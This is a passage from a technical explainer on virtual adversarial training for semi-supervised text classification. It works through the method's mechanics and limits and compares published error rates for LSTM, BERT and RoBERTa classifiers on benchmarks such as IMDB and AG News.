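2. Draw a random $d$, run the classifier on $s + \xi d$, and backpropagate the KL divergence to the embeddings to get $g$.
3. Scale $g$ to length $\epsilon$ to get $r$.
4. Run the classifier on $s + r$ and backpropagate the KL divergence to the weights.

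With one step of power iteration, virtual adversarial training takes three forward and two backward passes on an unlabelled text. A labelled text needs one more backward pass for its ordinary loss, for a total of three of each, which is about three times the computation of ordinary training. Each further step of power iteration would add one forward and one backward pass.

Total training time can rise by much more than a factor of three because there are more texts and training converges more slowly. In *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained an LSTM on IMDB with ordinary cross-entropy in five epochs of about three minutes each, or 15 minutes in total. When they added adversarial and virtual adversarial losses and a penalty on uncertain predictions, training took roughly 45 epochs of 20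 minutes each, or 15 hours.

The method adds two settings, the perturbation size $\epsilon$ and the loss weight $\alpha$, whose effects are interchangeable when perturbations are small. The weighted loss is then about $\frac{1}{2}\alpha\epsilon^2\lambda_1$, so doubling $\epsilon$ has the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$. In their general paper on virtual adversarial training, Miyato and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 1 in all benchmark experiments and tuned only $\epsilon$.

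### The worked example without its label

Suppose the label of the text in the earlier logistic example is unknown. The text was $s = (1, 0, 0, 1)$, and the weights were $w = (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8)$, a vector of length 1. The logit was 1.4, the probability of label 1 was 0.80, and $\epsilon$ was 1.

For this classifier, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to $r$ is $(q - p)\,w$, where $p$ is the probability of label 1 for the original text and $q$ is the probability after the shift. At $r = 0$, $q = p$, so the gradient is zero. With the random vector $d = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and $\xi = 0.01$, the shift $\xi d$ raises the logit by 0.007 and the probability by 0.0011, so $g$ is about (0.0007, 0, 0, 0.0009). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), which equals $w$. A single step has removed the two components that don't affect the classifier's output and weighted the other two correctly.

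Starting from $-d$ would have given $-w$ instead. Both lie on the right line, but they are not equally harmful:

| Perturbation | Logit | Probability of label 1 | Exact KL | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = w$ | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| $r = -w$ | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.095 | 0.079 |

The estimate comes from the formula $\frac{1}{2}p(1-p)\epsilon^2\|w\|^2$, which Miyato and colleagues gave for logistic classifiers in 2015. It is the same for $w$ and $-w$ because reversing the sign of $r$ does not change $r^\top H r$. The exact divergence is larger for $-w$, which moves the text towards the decision boundary, where the probability changes faster.

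Half of all random starts lead to the weaker perturbation. Computing the divergence for both signs and keeping the larger would fix this with one extra forward pass, but the published algorithm uses whichever sign the random start produces. Since it draws a new $d$ at every training step, it shifts each text in both directions over the course of training.

### Why smoothness can help

The virtual adversarial loss contains no information about which class is correct. It can reduce errors only if texts that are close together usually have the same label, so that the true boundary between classes runs through regions with few texts.

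The formula for the logistic classifier shows how the loss uses this assumption. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a text on the boundary, 0.16 for one with a probability of 80%, and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. A text on the boundary adds about 25 times as much to the loss as one that the classifier is 99% sure about. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the boundary out of a dense group of unlabelled texts and into a gap between groups.

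Miyato and colleagues demonstrated virtual adversarial training on 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the classifier gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the loss was high along the boundary that split them. After ten updates, the boundary still crossed the data. Further training moved it away from the points, and the classifier extended the few labels to the other points in their clusters.

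Tests on real images also provide good evidence for the method. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) reimplemented several methods on one network and gave each the same large tuning budget. On CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labels, virtual adversarial training reduced the error rate from 20.26% to 13.86%, while three other semi-supervised methods reached between 15.87% and 17.78%. Adding a penalty on uncertain predictions to virtual adversarial training lowered its error rate to 13.13%. However, a network pretrained on a large labelled set of other photographs, then fine-tuned on the 4,000 labelled images, reached 12.09% without using the unlabelled images.

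### When the assumption fails

A classifier that gives every text the same probabilities has a virtual adversarial loss of zero. Only the loss on labelled texts prevents this outcome, so it must have enough weight in training. Miyato and colleagues noted in 2015 that a model can score well on smoothness by flattening its predictions everywhere, but that it loses accuracy as a result.

Words that are close in the embedding space also don't always have similar meanings. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" can start out as near neighbours. The loss trains the classifier to make similar predictions around each text, so if $\epsilon$ is large enough to turn one of these words into the other, the loss wrongly penalises the classifier for distinguishing them. In a poster on their text experiments, Miyato and colleagues stressed that pretraining on unlabelled text matters for this reason, as it gives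 the embeddings some meaning before they are perturbed. With random embeddings, a word's neighbours would be arbitrary.

Some tasks have no sparse region between classes for the decision boundary to move into. When a classifier predicts star ratings, for example, many reviews could reasonably have received either three or four stars, so moving the boundary between those ratings to a sparser region would put it in the wrong place.

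The unlabelled texts may also come from a different source than the labelled ones. Most experiments avoid this problem because researchers create the unlabelled set by hiding some of the labels in a labelled dataset. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a developer who has a few photographs of each of ten people and adds a large collection of strangers' faces. Hardly any of the new images belong to the ten classes, yet the loss still moves the decision boundary to fit them. They found that accuracy can fall sharply when the unlabelled images have different classes from the labelled ones, and a later survey, *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (2022), describes the same problem. A news-topic classifier could have this problem if its unlabelled articles covered subjects outside its list of topics.

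Adding unlabelled text can increase errors even when it comes from the same source. Sachan and colleagues found that the benefit on IMDB levelled off at 25,000 unlabelled reviews, and that the error rate then rose sharply as they added more. They suggested using about as many unlabelled texts as labelled ones. The reason for the decline is unclear. Each training step used equal amounts of labelled and unlabelled text, so the extra reviews did not give the unlabelled losses more weight. In *SeqVAT*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2020) found that performance on tasks that label every word kept improving with up to about 20 times as much unlabelled as labelled text. The IMDB result alone is therefore not enough to support a general ratio.

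### Confident mistakes

The method can strengthen an error because it uses the classifier's own prediction as the target. Suppose the correct label in the worked example is 0, so the classifier's 80% for label 1 is a mistake. With $r = -w$, the logit drops to 0.4, and training pushes the perturbed prediction back towards 80%. The gradient step raises the two non-zero weights, at rates of 0.08 and 0.04. This also raises the logit of the unperturbed text, so the probability of the wrong label rises above 80%.

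With $r = w$, the step lowers the weights at rates of 0.18 and 0.21, and the classifier becomes less sure. In this example, the more harmful perturbation reinforces the mistake, while the one from an unlucky sign weakens it.

A mistake made with 99% confidence is harder to undo. The loss around such a text is close to zero, so it barely changes the classifier, and only labelled texts can correct the error. The loss also pushes the classifier towards the same wrong answer for nearby inputs. Miyato and colleagues suspected this kind of "wrong label" propagation when virtual adversarial training did worse than their baseline on Rotten Tomatoes.

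Chen and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare the method with self-training, which adds a model's predictions to the training data as if they were correct, and with entropy minimisation, the penalty on uncertain predictions used by Sachan and colleagues. Both reinforce the model's initial prediction. A consistency loss instead compares the predictions for two similar inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that if one prediction is right, training may correct the other.

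The argument is weaker for virtual adversarial training than for methods that treat the predictions for the original and perturbed text equally. Virtual adversarial training holds the original prediction constant and trains only the perturbed one to match it. If the perturbed prediction was the right one, the loss moves it towards the error. The model can then correct the error only indirectly, when training on other texts changes weights that also affect this one.

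The comparison with entropy minimisation has some support. Sachan and colleagues plotted the probabilities behind each model's wrong predictions on IMDB. The model trained with entropy minimisation was highly confident in its mistakes, while the one trained with virtual adversarial training spread its probabilities more evenly. A confidence threshold for passing doubtful texts to a person would therefore catch more of the second model's errors.

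### SeqVAT and labels for every word

Some tasks need a label for each word. In named entity recognition, for example, a model marks which words belong to the names of people, places or organisations. Many such models end in a conditional random field (CRF), which scores the whole sequence of labels at once and accounts for which labels tend to follow each other. Chen and colleagues give the example of a song title, which is more likely to come after a singer's name than after the name of a travel company.

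Virtual adversarial training is hard to apply to a CRF because the KL divergence requires a probability for every possible label sequence, and a 10-word sentence with 9 possible labels per word has about 3.5 billion of them. Earlier work avoided the problem by computing a separate divergence for each word, which ignores the links between labels.

SeqVAT approximates the full distribution with a short list. For each unperturbed sentence, a search finds the $k$ most probable label sequences $S_1, \dots, S_k$. The model's distribution then has $k + 1$ entries:

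$$\left(p(S_1),\; p(S_2),\; \dots,\; p(S_k),\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p(S_i)\right)$$

The last entry collects the probability of all the remaining sequences. The perturbed sentence gets a distribution over the same $k + 1$ entries, and the usual approximation finds the perturbation that makes the two distributions differ most. Because the last entry holds only a total, a perturbation that only moves probability among the remaining sequences has no effect on the loss. Chen and colleagues used a $k$ of 3 for news text and 9 for spoken language, after finding that the best value differed between datasets. They perturbed character embeddings as well as word embeddings, each with its own norm bound.

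The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the model finds. The CoNLL 2000 task is to divide sentences into short phrases, and the CoNLL 2003 task is named entity recognition. Cross-view training, a rival method, trains a model to give the same labels when it sees only part of a sentence. All the models have a CRF.

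| Training | Unlabelled text | CoNLL 2000 | CoNLL 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.18 | 91.20 |
| Virtual adversarial, word by word | no | 95.21 | 91.55 |
| SeqVAT | no | 95.45 | 91.76 |
| Virtual adversarial, word by word | yes | 96.12 | 91.70 |
| Cross-view | yes | 96.19 | 92.08 |
| SeqVAT | yes | 96.34 | 92.27 |

SeqVAT with unlabelled text also had the highest score on all six of Amazon's internal datasets. The differences are small, but Chen and colleagues report that they are statistically significant. Most of SeqVAT's gain on CoNLL 2000 comes from unlabelled text, which improves even the word-by-word method by 0.91 points. On CoNLL 2003, unlabelled text adds only 0.15 points to the word-by-word method, and comparing whole label sequences adds another 0.57.

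### Replacing whole words without labels

Sato and colleagues also used their restricted perturbations, which point towards real words, in virtual adversarial training. They chose the weights on those directions using the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the weights. The perturbed embeddings still lie between those of real words, however.

Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, replaced the words themselves, in a method they called VAT-D. HotFlip's estimate of the effect of a swap would be the natural way to choose the replacements, but it depends on the first-order gradient, which is zero here. Park and colleagues solved this by changing the target. They sharpened the prediction for the original text, raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

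$$p^{\text{sharp}}_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

They used a $T$ of 0.5 for topic classification, which squares the probabilities. In the logistic example, 0.80 becomes 0.94. The divergence between the sharpened target and the actual prediction is no longer zero at the original text, and its gradient there is $(0.80 - 0.94)\,w$, or $-0.14\,w$. Swaps that lower the logit therefore increase the loss. Because the gradient always points away from the predicted class, sharpening also determines the sign of the direction, which is random under power iteration.

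The method picks a quarter of the positions in a text at random. A pretrained masked language model supplies the ten most likely tokens for each position, and the method swaps in the one with the highest HotFlip estimate, computed from the gradient of the sharpened divergence. It makes all the swaps at once to save time. Training takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 1.7 times for methods that edit or paraphrase the text without gradients.

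The benefit was largest with few labels. With ten labelled articles per class on AG News, accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 82.3% for embedding perturbations. With 2,500 per class, the gap shrank to half a percentage point. But the classifier also trains towards the sharpened target, so it learns to be more confident than its own prediction, which could make confident mistakes worse, much as entropy minimisation does. Park and colleagues sharpened the targets of the competing methods too, so the comparison does not show how much sharpening helped or hurt.

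Substituting real words can again change the meaning of the text. In the published examples, "the Indonesian embassy in Paris" became "the Jakarta embassy in Paris", a Polish musician became a Warsaw musician, and a question that began "What is the perfect gift" became "What will the perfect gift". Park and colleagues point out that such changes matter little for topic classification, but that tasks that depend on facts would need further checks. Sentiment classification would probably need them too, because a masked language model can easily propose "terrible" in place of "great".

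## Error rates on text classification benchmarks

Miyato and colleagues proposed embedding perturbations only as a regulariser, so the relevant measure is a classifier's error rate on unaltered texts. In their experiments, adversarial training lowered this rate on all five datasets, and virtual adversarial training (VAT) lowered it on four. Later results are more mixed, partly because researchers found better ways to train the underlying networks.

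### The original experiments

Miyato and colleagues pretrained an LSTM with 1,024 units for 100,000 steps to predict the next word in a dataset's labelled and unlabelled texts, then used its weights and embeddings to initialise every classifier. The baseline had this pretraining and dropout but no perturbations. The researchers chose the architecture, batch size and number of training steps by how well the baseline did on held-out texts, so those choices did not favour the perturbed classifiers.

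| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | DBpedia | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% | 6.24% | 7.40% | 0.90% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 5.61% | 7.12% | 0.79% | 16.8% |
| VAT | 5.91% | 5.54% | 7.05% | 0.76% | 19.1% |
| Adversarial and VAT | 6.09% | 5.40% | 6.97% | not reported | 16.6% |

On IMDB, adversarial training cut misclassified reviews from about 1,850 to 1,550, and VAT cut them to 1,480. Both gains are far larger than the standard error of about 40 reviews. The evidence that VAT is better than adversarial training is weaker, because the two differ by only about 75 reviews and Miyato and colleagues did not report how much results varied across repeated runs.

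Johnson and Zhang had already reached an error rate of 5.94% on IMDB, but they used a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text in both directions, and extra embeddings from convolutional networks. VAT matched this rate with a one-directional LSTM. Using a bidirectional LSTM with VAT did not improve the error rate on IMDB, but lowered it on RCV1 from 7.05% to 6.71%. Miyato and colleagues attribute the improvement to the very long articles in RCV1.

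The perturbations helped least on RCV1, where even combining both losses removed only 6% of the baseline's errors. The main reason is probably not VAT's single step of power iteration, although that step might find a poor perturbation with 55 topics. Ordinary adversarial training does not use power iteration, and it gained even less than VAT.

Miyato and colleagues also found that both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline on the IMDB test reviews. Later in training, the baseline and the adversarially trained classifier began to overfit, while the loss under VAT stayed low. Adversarial training perturbs only the labelled reviews, so the classifier eventually overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations. VAT also perturbs the unlabelled reviews, which makes its task harder to memorise. Sachan and colleagues saw the same order in their network, where ordinary training began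 to overfit after 5 epochs and adversarial training after 10, while VAT hardly overfitted.

### A second implementation

Sato and colleagues reimplemented both methods and compared them with their own restricted versions, which shift word embeddings only by combinations of directions towards neighbouring words.

| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | DBpedia | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
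| Baseline | 7.05% | 6.24% | 12.01% | 0.94% | 17.36% |
| Adversarial | 6.12% | 5.94% | 10.93% | 0.92% | 15.84% |
| Adversarial, restricted | 6.08% | 5.58% | 10.07% | 0.99% | 14.24% |
| VAT | 5.69% | 5.66% | 11.80% | 0.91% | 14.26% |
| VAT, restricted | 5.66% | 5.18% | 11.68% | 0.93% | 14.12% |

The IMDB result held up well when Sato and colleagues repeated the experiment. All three error rates were slightly lower than those Miyato and colleagues reported, and the baseline improved the most, so the gain from adversarial training shrank from 1.18 to 0.93 percentage points. Early stopping may explain this. Sato and colleagues stopped each run based on performance on held-out reviews, whereas Miyato and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, which raises the error rate of whichever classifier overfits first.

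The gains were smaller on Elec than in the original study, and they almost disappeared on DBpedia. Miyato and colleagues tuned $\epsilon$ for each dataset, but Sato and colleagues used 5 for all of them, which may have been a poor value for DBpedia.

The restriction made almost no difference on IMDB, where it changed the outcome for about ten reviews. It helped on Elec and, with labels, on RCV1. On DBpedia, restricted adversarial training did slightly worse than no perturbation. When Sato and colleagues moved each word only towards its single best neighbour, they lost most of the benefit of adversarial training on IMDB, where the error rate was 6.64% with labels and 6.30% with VAT.

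### The disagreement over Rotten Tomatoes

On Rotten Tomatoes, virtual adversarial training raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1% in the first study and lowered it from 17.36% to 14.26% in the second. Miyato and colleagues suggested that the error rose because the labelled sentences were too few and too short. The loss on the unlabelled Amazon reviews would then outweigh the loss on the labelled sentences, and the classifier would learn to resist perturbations instead of learning the right answers. Adding the adversarial loss, which uses labels, lowered the error rate to 16.6%, which is consistent with this explanation.

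Sato and colleagues used the same small set of short snippets and the same Amazon reviews, and also weighted the two losses equally. A small labelled dataset of short texts therefore does not by itself make VAT fail. The losses may still have been out of balance in the first study, but the training set-up would then be the cause. Early stopping is the obvious candidate, because it would end a run before the smoothness loss reduced the classifier's accuracy. Batch size also differed: Miyato and colleagues used 64 labelled and 512 other texts per step, while Sato and colleagues list a batch size of 32. Neither team varied these settings one at a time, so the cause is uncertain.

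Chance could also explain some of the disagreement. The increase in the first study averages about 13 snippets per test split over five splits. The decrease in the second is 33 snippets, roughly two and a half times the standard error of one error rate on a single split. Neither result is conclusive, but they differ by more than four percentage points, which is hard to explain by the choice of test snippets alone.

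### What pretraining contributed

The baseline error rate on RCV1 was 7.40% in the first study and 12.01% in the second. Sato and colleagues explain that they lacked the computing resources to pretrain large language models for RCV1 and DBpedia. Weaker pretraining therefore raised the error rate on RCV1 by up to 4.6 points. The best perturbation lowered it by only 1.9 points, leaving it well above the first study's baseline.

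The baseline's error rate on DBpedia rose only slightly, from 0.90% to 0.94%. DBpedia has over 500,000 labelled training texts, compared with about 14,000 for RCV1, so the network can probably learn from the labels what it did not learn in pretraining.

Pretraining also reduced error more than VAT did in the early work on IMDB. Sachan and colleagues list Dai and Le's LSTM at 10.00% error without pretraining and 7.24% with it, a reduction of 2.76 points. VAT reduced the error of a similar baseline by 1.48 points.

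But pretraining was partly compensating for poor training. Sachan and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM from random weights, with only its word embeddings pretrained, using word2vec, which learns from which words occur near each other. They backpropagated through the whole review instead of only 400 words, used a vocabulary of 80,000 words, and kept adjusting the embeddings during training. The network's error rate was 6.43%, almost a point below Miyato and colleagues' fully pretrained baseline. Reducing the vocabulary to 30,000 words raised the error rate to 7.78%, and starting from random embeddings raised it to 7.64%. Rare words are often strong clues to the class, which would explain why the vocabulary matters so much.

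They then added other losses to the ordinary cross-entropy, one or more at a time. Entropy minimisation is the penalty on uncertain predictions.

| Added losses | Labelled reviews only | With unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.43% | not applicable |
| Entropy minimisation | 6.46% | 5.78% |
| Adversarial | 5.96% | not applicable |
| VAT | 5.98% | 5.52% |
| VAT and entropy minimisation | not reported | 4.47% |
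| All three | 5.68% | 4.32% |

Adversarial training removed 7% of the errors in Sachan and colleagues' study, compared with 16% in the original study. A better-trained network seems to leave fewer errors for adversarial training to correct. The implementations also differ, as Sachan and colleagues left the embeddings unnormalised after early tests showed that normalisation lowered accuracy.

On labelled reviews alone, VAT did as well as adversarial training, even though it uses the model's own prediction in place of the label. Adding unlabelled reviews lowered VAT's error rate by another half a percentage point. Combining VAT with entropy minimisation gave the largest improvement, lowering the error rate from 5.52% to 4.47%. The two losses probably work well together because each penalises an easy solution to the other. VAT alone allows a classifier to make every prediction equally uncertain,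 and entropy minimisation alone allows it to draw a sharp boundary through a dense group of reviews. Adding the labelled adversarial loss to both reduced the number of errors by only about 40 out of 25,000 reviews.

The 4.32% error rate on IMDB is not strictly comparable with the other scores, because Sachan and colleagues used the IMDB test reviews, without their labels, as training text. VAT could therefore smooth the classifier around the reviews it would be tested on, and the error rate on new reviews might be higher. They kept the test texts out of training for AG News and DBpedia, where the combined losses still lowered the error rate, from 5.62% to 4.95% on AG News and from 0.91% to 0.70% on DBpedia, so the method does not depend entirely on access to the test texts.

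### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

Miyato and colleagues also took how the word embeddings moved as a sign of improvement. VAT separated "good" and "bad" about as much as adversarial training did, making "bad" the 21st-nearest word to "good".

The embeddings also came to reflect the strength of a word's sentiment. After VAT, "good" fell from third to 15th among the neighbours of "great", which is much stronger praise. The 15 words nearest to "great" also moved closer to it. Their distances were 0.159 to 0.331 after the two adversarial methods, and 0.244 to 0.399 for the baseline and a control with random noise.

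Training without perturbations can also separate words with opposite meanings. In the word2vec embeddings that Sachan and colleagues started from, "bad" was the ninth-nearest word to "good", and ordinary training on the labels removed it from the top ten. After training with all the losses, the nearest words included "funny", "well-acted", "thought-provoking" and "recommendable". These words tend to appear in positive reviews but are not synonyms of "good", so the embeddings had become more useful for classifying film reviews without becoming a better guide to meaning.

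Neither team tested whether the embeddings' movement caused the lower error rates. The two might only occur together, since any classifier that gets better at sentiment would tend to move "good" and "bad" apart.

### IMDB after better pretraining

By 2018, better pretraining alone could beat the original VAT result. Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT pretrains a language model on general text, then fine-tunes it for the task, gradually unfreezing its layers. Sachan and colleagues quote its IMDB error rate as 4.60%, without adversarial perturbations. They consider a direct comparison with their own 4.32% unfair because ULMFiT uses a three-layer LSTM and their network has only one layer. With three layers, their network reached 4.15%.

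BERT had almost the same error rate on IMDB as the VAT-trained LSTM of 2016. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *USB*, a benchmark for semi-supervised learning, fine-tuned BERT on 23,000 labelled reviews and got an error rate of about 5.85%. The length of the reviews may partly explain why it did no better. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the longest IMDB review has 2,506 words, so truncation can remove the verdict at the end of a long review.

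The number of labels a classifier needed fell much more. In the same benchmark, the best method reached a 7.24% error rate on IMDB with 20 labelled reviews, ten per class, the same rate that Dai and Le's pretrained LSTM reached with 25,000.

### VAT on BERT with few labels

Most of the methods that do well with so few labels still train for consistent predictions, but they alter the text instead of its embeddings. Unsupervised data augmentation (UDA) translates a text into another language and back, then trains the model to make the same prediction for this paraphrase as for the original. FixMatch takes the class the model rates most probable as the text's label if that probability passes a threshold, then trains the model to give the paraphrase the same label. AdaMatch also adjusts the predictions so that the classes occur in the expected proportions. SimMatch adds a loss that compares the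 model's internal representations of different texts.

The table gives some of Wang and colleagues' error rates for BERT, with the spread over three random seeds.

| Method | IMDB, 10 per class | AG News, 10 per class | IMDB, 50 per class | AG News, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts only | 20.63 ± 3.13% | 15.01 ± 1.21% | 13.47 ± 0.55% | 13.00 ± 1.00% |
| VAT | 32.59 ± 4.69% | 15.00 ± 1.12% | 14.42 ± 2.53% | 11.59 ± 0.94% |
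| UDA | 9.36 ± 1.26% | 18.73 ± 2.68% | 8.33 ± 0.61% | 12.34 ± 1.90% |
| FixMatch | 8.20 ± 0.29% | 22.80 ± 5.18% | 7.36 ± 0.07% | 11.43 ± 0.65% |
| AdaMatch | 9.62 ± 1.26% | 12.92 ± 1.53% | 7.81 ± 0.46% | 11.03 ± 0.62% |
| SimMatch | 7.24 ± 0.02% | 14.80 ± 0.57% | 7.44 ± 0.20% | 11.12 ± 0.15% |

With ten labelled reviews per class, VAT made BERT far worse on IMDB, while every method based on paraphrases more than halved the error rate. A paraphrase can change many words and keep the sentiment, so it varies the training text much more than a small shift in the embeddings does. On AG News with ten labels per class, VAT had no effect, but UDA and FixMatch did worse than BERT trained without unlabelled text, and their results varied widely between seeds.

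The full comparison has ten settings on five text datasets. VAT had a higher error rate than BERT trained on the labelled texts alone in three settings: both on IMDB and the smaller one on Yelp. In the other seven it lowered the error rate, usually by one or two points. Its average error rate over all ten was 33.50%, against 32.91% for BERT alone, but without one bad result on IMDB, VAT has a slightly lower average than BERT.

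These experiments make learning from few labels look easier than it is. Wang and colleagues chose the final version of each model using 2,000 labelled validation reviews for IMDB and 10,000 validation articles for AG News. A developer with only 20 labels could not do this, and would find it harder to notice when VAT or FixMatch was going wrong.

#### How much the baseline matters

A method's apparent benefit also depends heavily on how well BERT does without it. In *MixText*, Chen, Yang and Yang (2020) tested their own version of UDA on AG News with ten labels per class, and it cut BERT's error rate from 30.5% to 15.6%. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, UDA had a similar error rate of 18.73%, but this was worse than the 15.01% for BERT alone. The BERT baseline in *MixText* had about twice the error rate of the one in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, although both used the same model and the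 same number of labels.

The gap is similar on IMDB, where UDA's error rate with ten labels per class was 21.8% in Chen, Yang and Yang's study and 9.36% in the other. They had less than half as many unlabelled reviews and kept only the first 256 tokens of each text, which may explain some of the difference. Their method, MixText, blends the hidden vectors of two texts inside BERT and trains the model to predict the same blend of their labels. It did better than UDA on all four of their datasets, but they did not compare it with VAT. Its error rate on AG News was 11.6% with ten labels per class.

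#### A more favourable result with RoBERTa

Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023) got a better result with VAT on RoBERTa in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*. They also tested a simpler way to use unlabelled text, task-adaptive pretraining, which continues masked-word pretraining on the task's texts before fine-tuning on the labelled ones. Miyato and colleagues pretrained their LSTM in a similar way, so the study directly compares pretraining on the task's text with perturbing it.

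The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, where higher is better. The spread is over five seeds. Yahoo is a set of questions and answers sorted by topic, and Amazon is a set of product reviews rated one to five stars.

| Method | IMDB, 10 per class | SST-2, 20 per class | AG News, 10 per class | Amazon, 50 per class | Yahoo, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
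| Labelled texts only | 83.3 ± 7.4 | 74.7 ± 6.1 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 53.1 ± 0.7 | 65.4 ± 0.3 |
| Task-adaptive pretraining | 86.9 ± 2.8 | 82.6 ± 4.0 | 84.0 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 0.7 | 68.8 ± 0.7 |
| VAT | 90.2 ± 0.9 | 75.0 ± 12.0 | 87.5 ± 1.0 | 52.2 ± 1.3 | 66.9 ± 0.5 |
| FixMatch | 93.4 ± 0.1 | 37.3 ± 8.5 | 75.6 ± 8.7 | 55.9 ± 1.1 | 67.5 ± 1.0 |
| AdaMatch | 94.4 ± 0.4 | 42.6 ± 13.3 | 82.7 ± 5.9 | 55.5 ± 2.8 | 68.0 ± 0.7 |

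On IMDB, VAT raised RoBERTa's score by seven points with the same number of labels at which it had failed badly with BERT. RoBERTa is the stronger pretrained model, so its early predictions may have been good enough for VAT to build on. But VAT doesn't always help RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues also tried the model on Yelp with 50 labels per class, and the error rate was slightly higher with VAT (43.04%) than with labelled texts alone (42.56%).

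On SST-2, FixMatch's macro-F1 was close to 33, which is about what a classifier would score by putting every text into one of two equally common classes. Shi and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own wrong labels and becomes more and more sure of them. FixMatch is especially prone to this because it converts each confident prediction into a definite label. VAT mostly avoided the problem. It keeps the original probabilities as its target, so an uncertain prediction stays uncertain. Still, its scores on SST-2 had a spread of 12 points, which means that some runs went badly.

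Each dataset had a second setting with more labels. Across all ten settings, VAT and task-adaptive pretraining each scored higher in five. VAT scored higher in both settings on IMDB and AG News, pretraining did so on Amazon and Yahoo, and each scored higher in one SST-2 setting. Task-adaptive pretraining was the steadier choice, since its worst result was only 0.6 points below training on the labelled texts alone and it doesn't require choosing a perturbation size.

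#### VAT at three sizes of labelled set

The more recent *Semi-Supervised Learning with Balanced Deep Representation Distributions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares VAT on BERT over a wider range of labelled texts, with totals of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A total of 100 is about 25 per class on AG News, 20 on Yelp and 10 on Yahoo. The results are averages over five seeds, reported without a spread. Each cell shows the error rate with labelled texts only, then with VAT.

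| Labels in total | AG News | Yelp | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.1% → 13.2% | 65.6% → 75.6% | 43.6% → 46.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.2% → 11.4% | 46.2% → 44.9% | 32.4% → 31.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% → 10.2% | 41.7% → 43.4% | 28.7% → 29.9% |

VAT helped on all three datasets with 1,000 labels and on none with 10,000. With 100 labels, it helped only on AG News, where its error rate was slightly lower than those of UDA (14.5%) and FreeMatch (13.8%), a relative of FixMatch that adapts its confidence threshold during training. Li and colleagues' own method, which corrects for some classes being more spread out than others in the model's representations, had an error rate of 12.4%.

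On Yelp with 100 labels, VAT's error rate rose from 65.9% without unlabelled reviews to 70.1% with 200 and 75.6% with 20,000. The last figure is only slightly better than the 80% expected from guessing among the five star ratings. VAT relies on gaps between classes, which star ratings naturally lack. But FreeMatch had an error rate of 50.9% with the same unlabelled reviews, so the task alone cannot explain VAT's high error rate.

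The perturbation size may also partly explain VAT's result. Li and colleagues list a single $\epsilon$ of 5 for VAT, the value that worked for Miyato and colleagues on the normalised embeddings of an LSTM. BERT's embeddings have a different scale, and an $\epsilon$ that suits one dataset may not suit another. VAT might have done better with more tuning, but a developer with only 100 labels has few texts to tune it on.

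### Test texts in the training data

Old benchmarks are also difficult to use with pretrained models because the training data may already include the benchmark texts. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, and DBpedia's test texts describe Wikipedia entries, so BERT's training data probably included much of the same material, though without the category labels. This overlap may have helped BERT reach an error rate of 4.8% on DBpedia with only ten labelled texts per class in Chen, Yang and Yang's experiments.

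The problem is potentially worse for large language models that classify a text from an instruction alone. IMDB dates from 2011 and AG News from 2015, and anyone can download both with their labels. If a model's training data included those files, a low error rate could reflect memorised answers. Comparing such a model with the classifiers above would require searching its training data for the test texts, or using reviews and articles written after its training ended.

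## Random noise compared with adversarial perturbations

Adding random noise to word embeddings takes less computation than adding an adversarial perturbation, because it needs no gradient. If noise lowered the error rate as much, there would be no reason to compute the gradient. In theory, noise should help very little, and this is roughly true on labelled text. On unlabelled text, it helps more than the theory suggests.

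### Noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient

To first order, a small shift changes the loss only through its component along the gradient. An adversarial perturbation lies entirely along the gradient, while random noise can point in any direction.

The squared components of a unit vector in $n$ dimensions add up to 1, so if the vector's direction is random, each squared component averages $1/n$. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along the gradient, the vector's component on that axis is the cosine of its angle with the gradient, which therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the roughly 61,000 embedding components of an average IMDB review, that is about 1/247, and the angle is usually within a quarter of a degree of 90°.

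With an $\epsilon$ of 5, an adversarial perturbation moves the review 5 units in the harmful direction. Noise of the same length moves it only about 0.02 units along that line, and half the time in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. To move the review 5 units, noise would typically need a length of about 1,240, five times the length of the review's vector. The difference is much smaller in the four-component example used earlier, where the typical cosine between the noise and the gradient is 1/2, so noise would be a fair substitute for the gradient.

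Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for changing a classifier's label. If the decision boundary is flat or curves very little, random noise must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label. But an attacker who can search a random subspace with only 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation just ten times as long as the shortest one.

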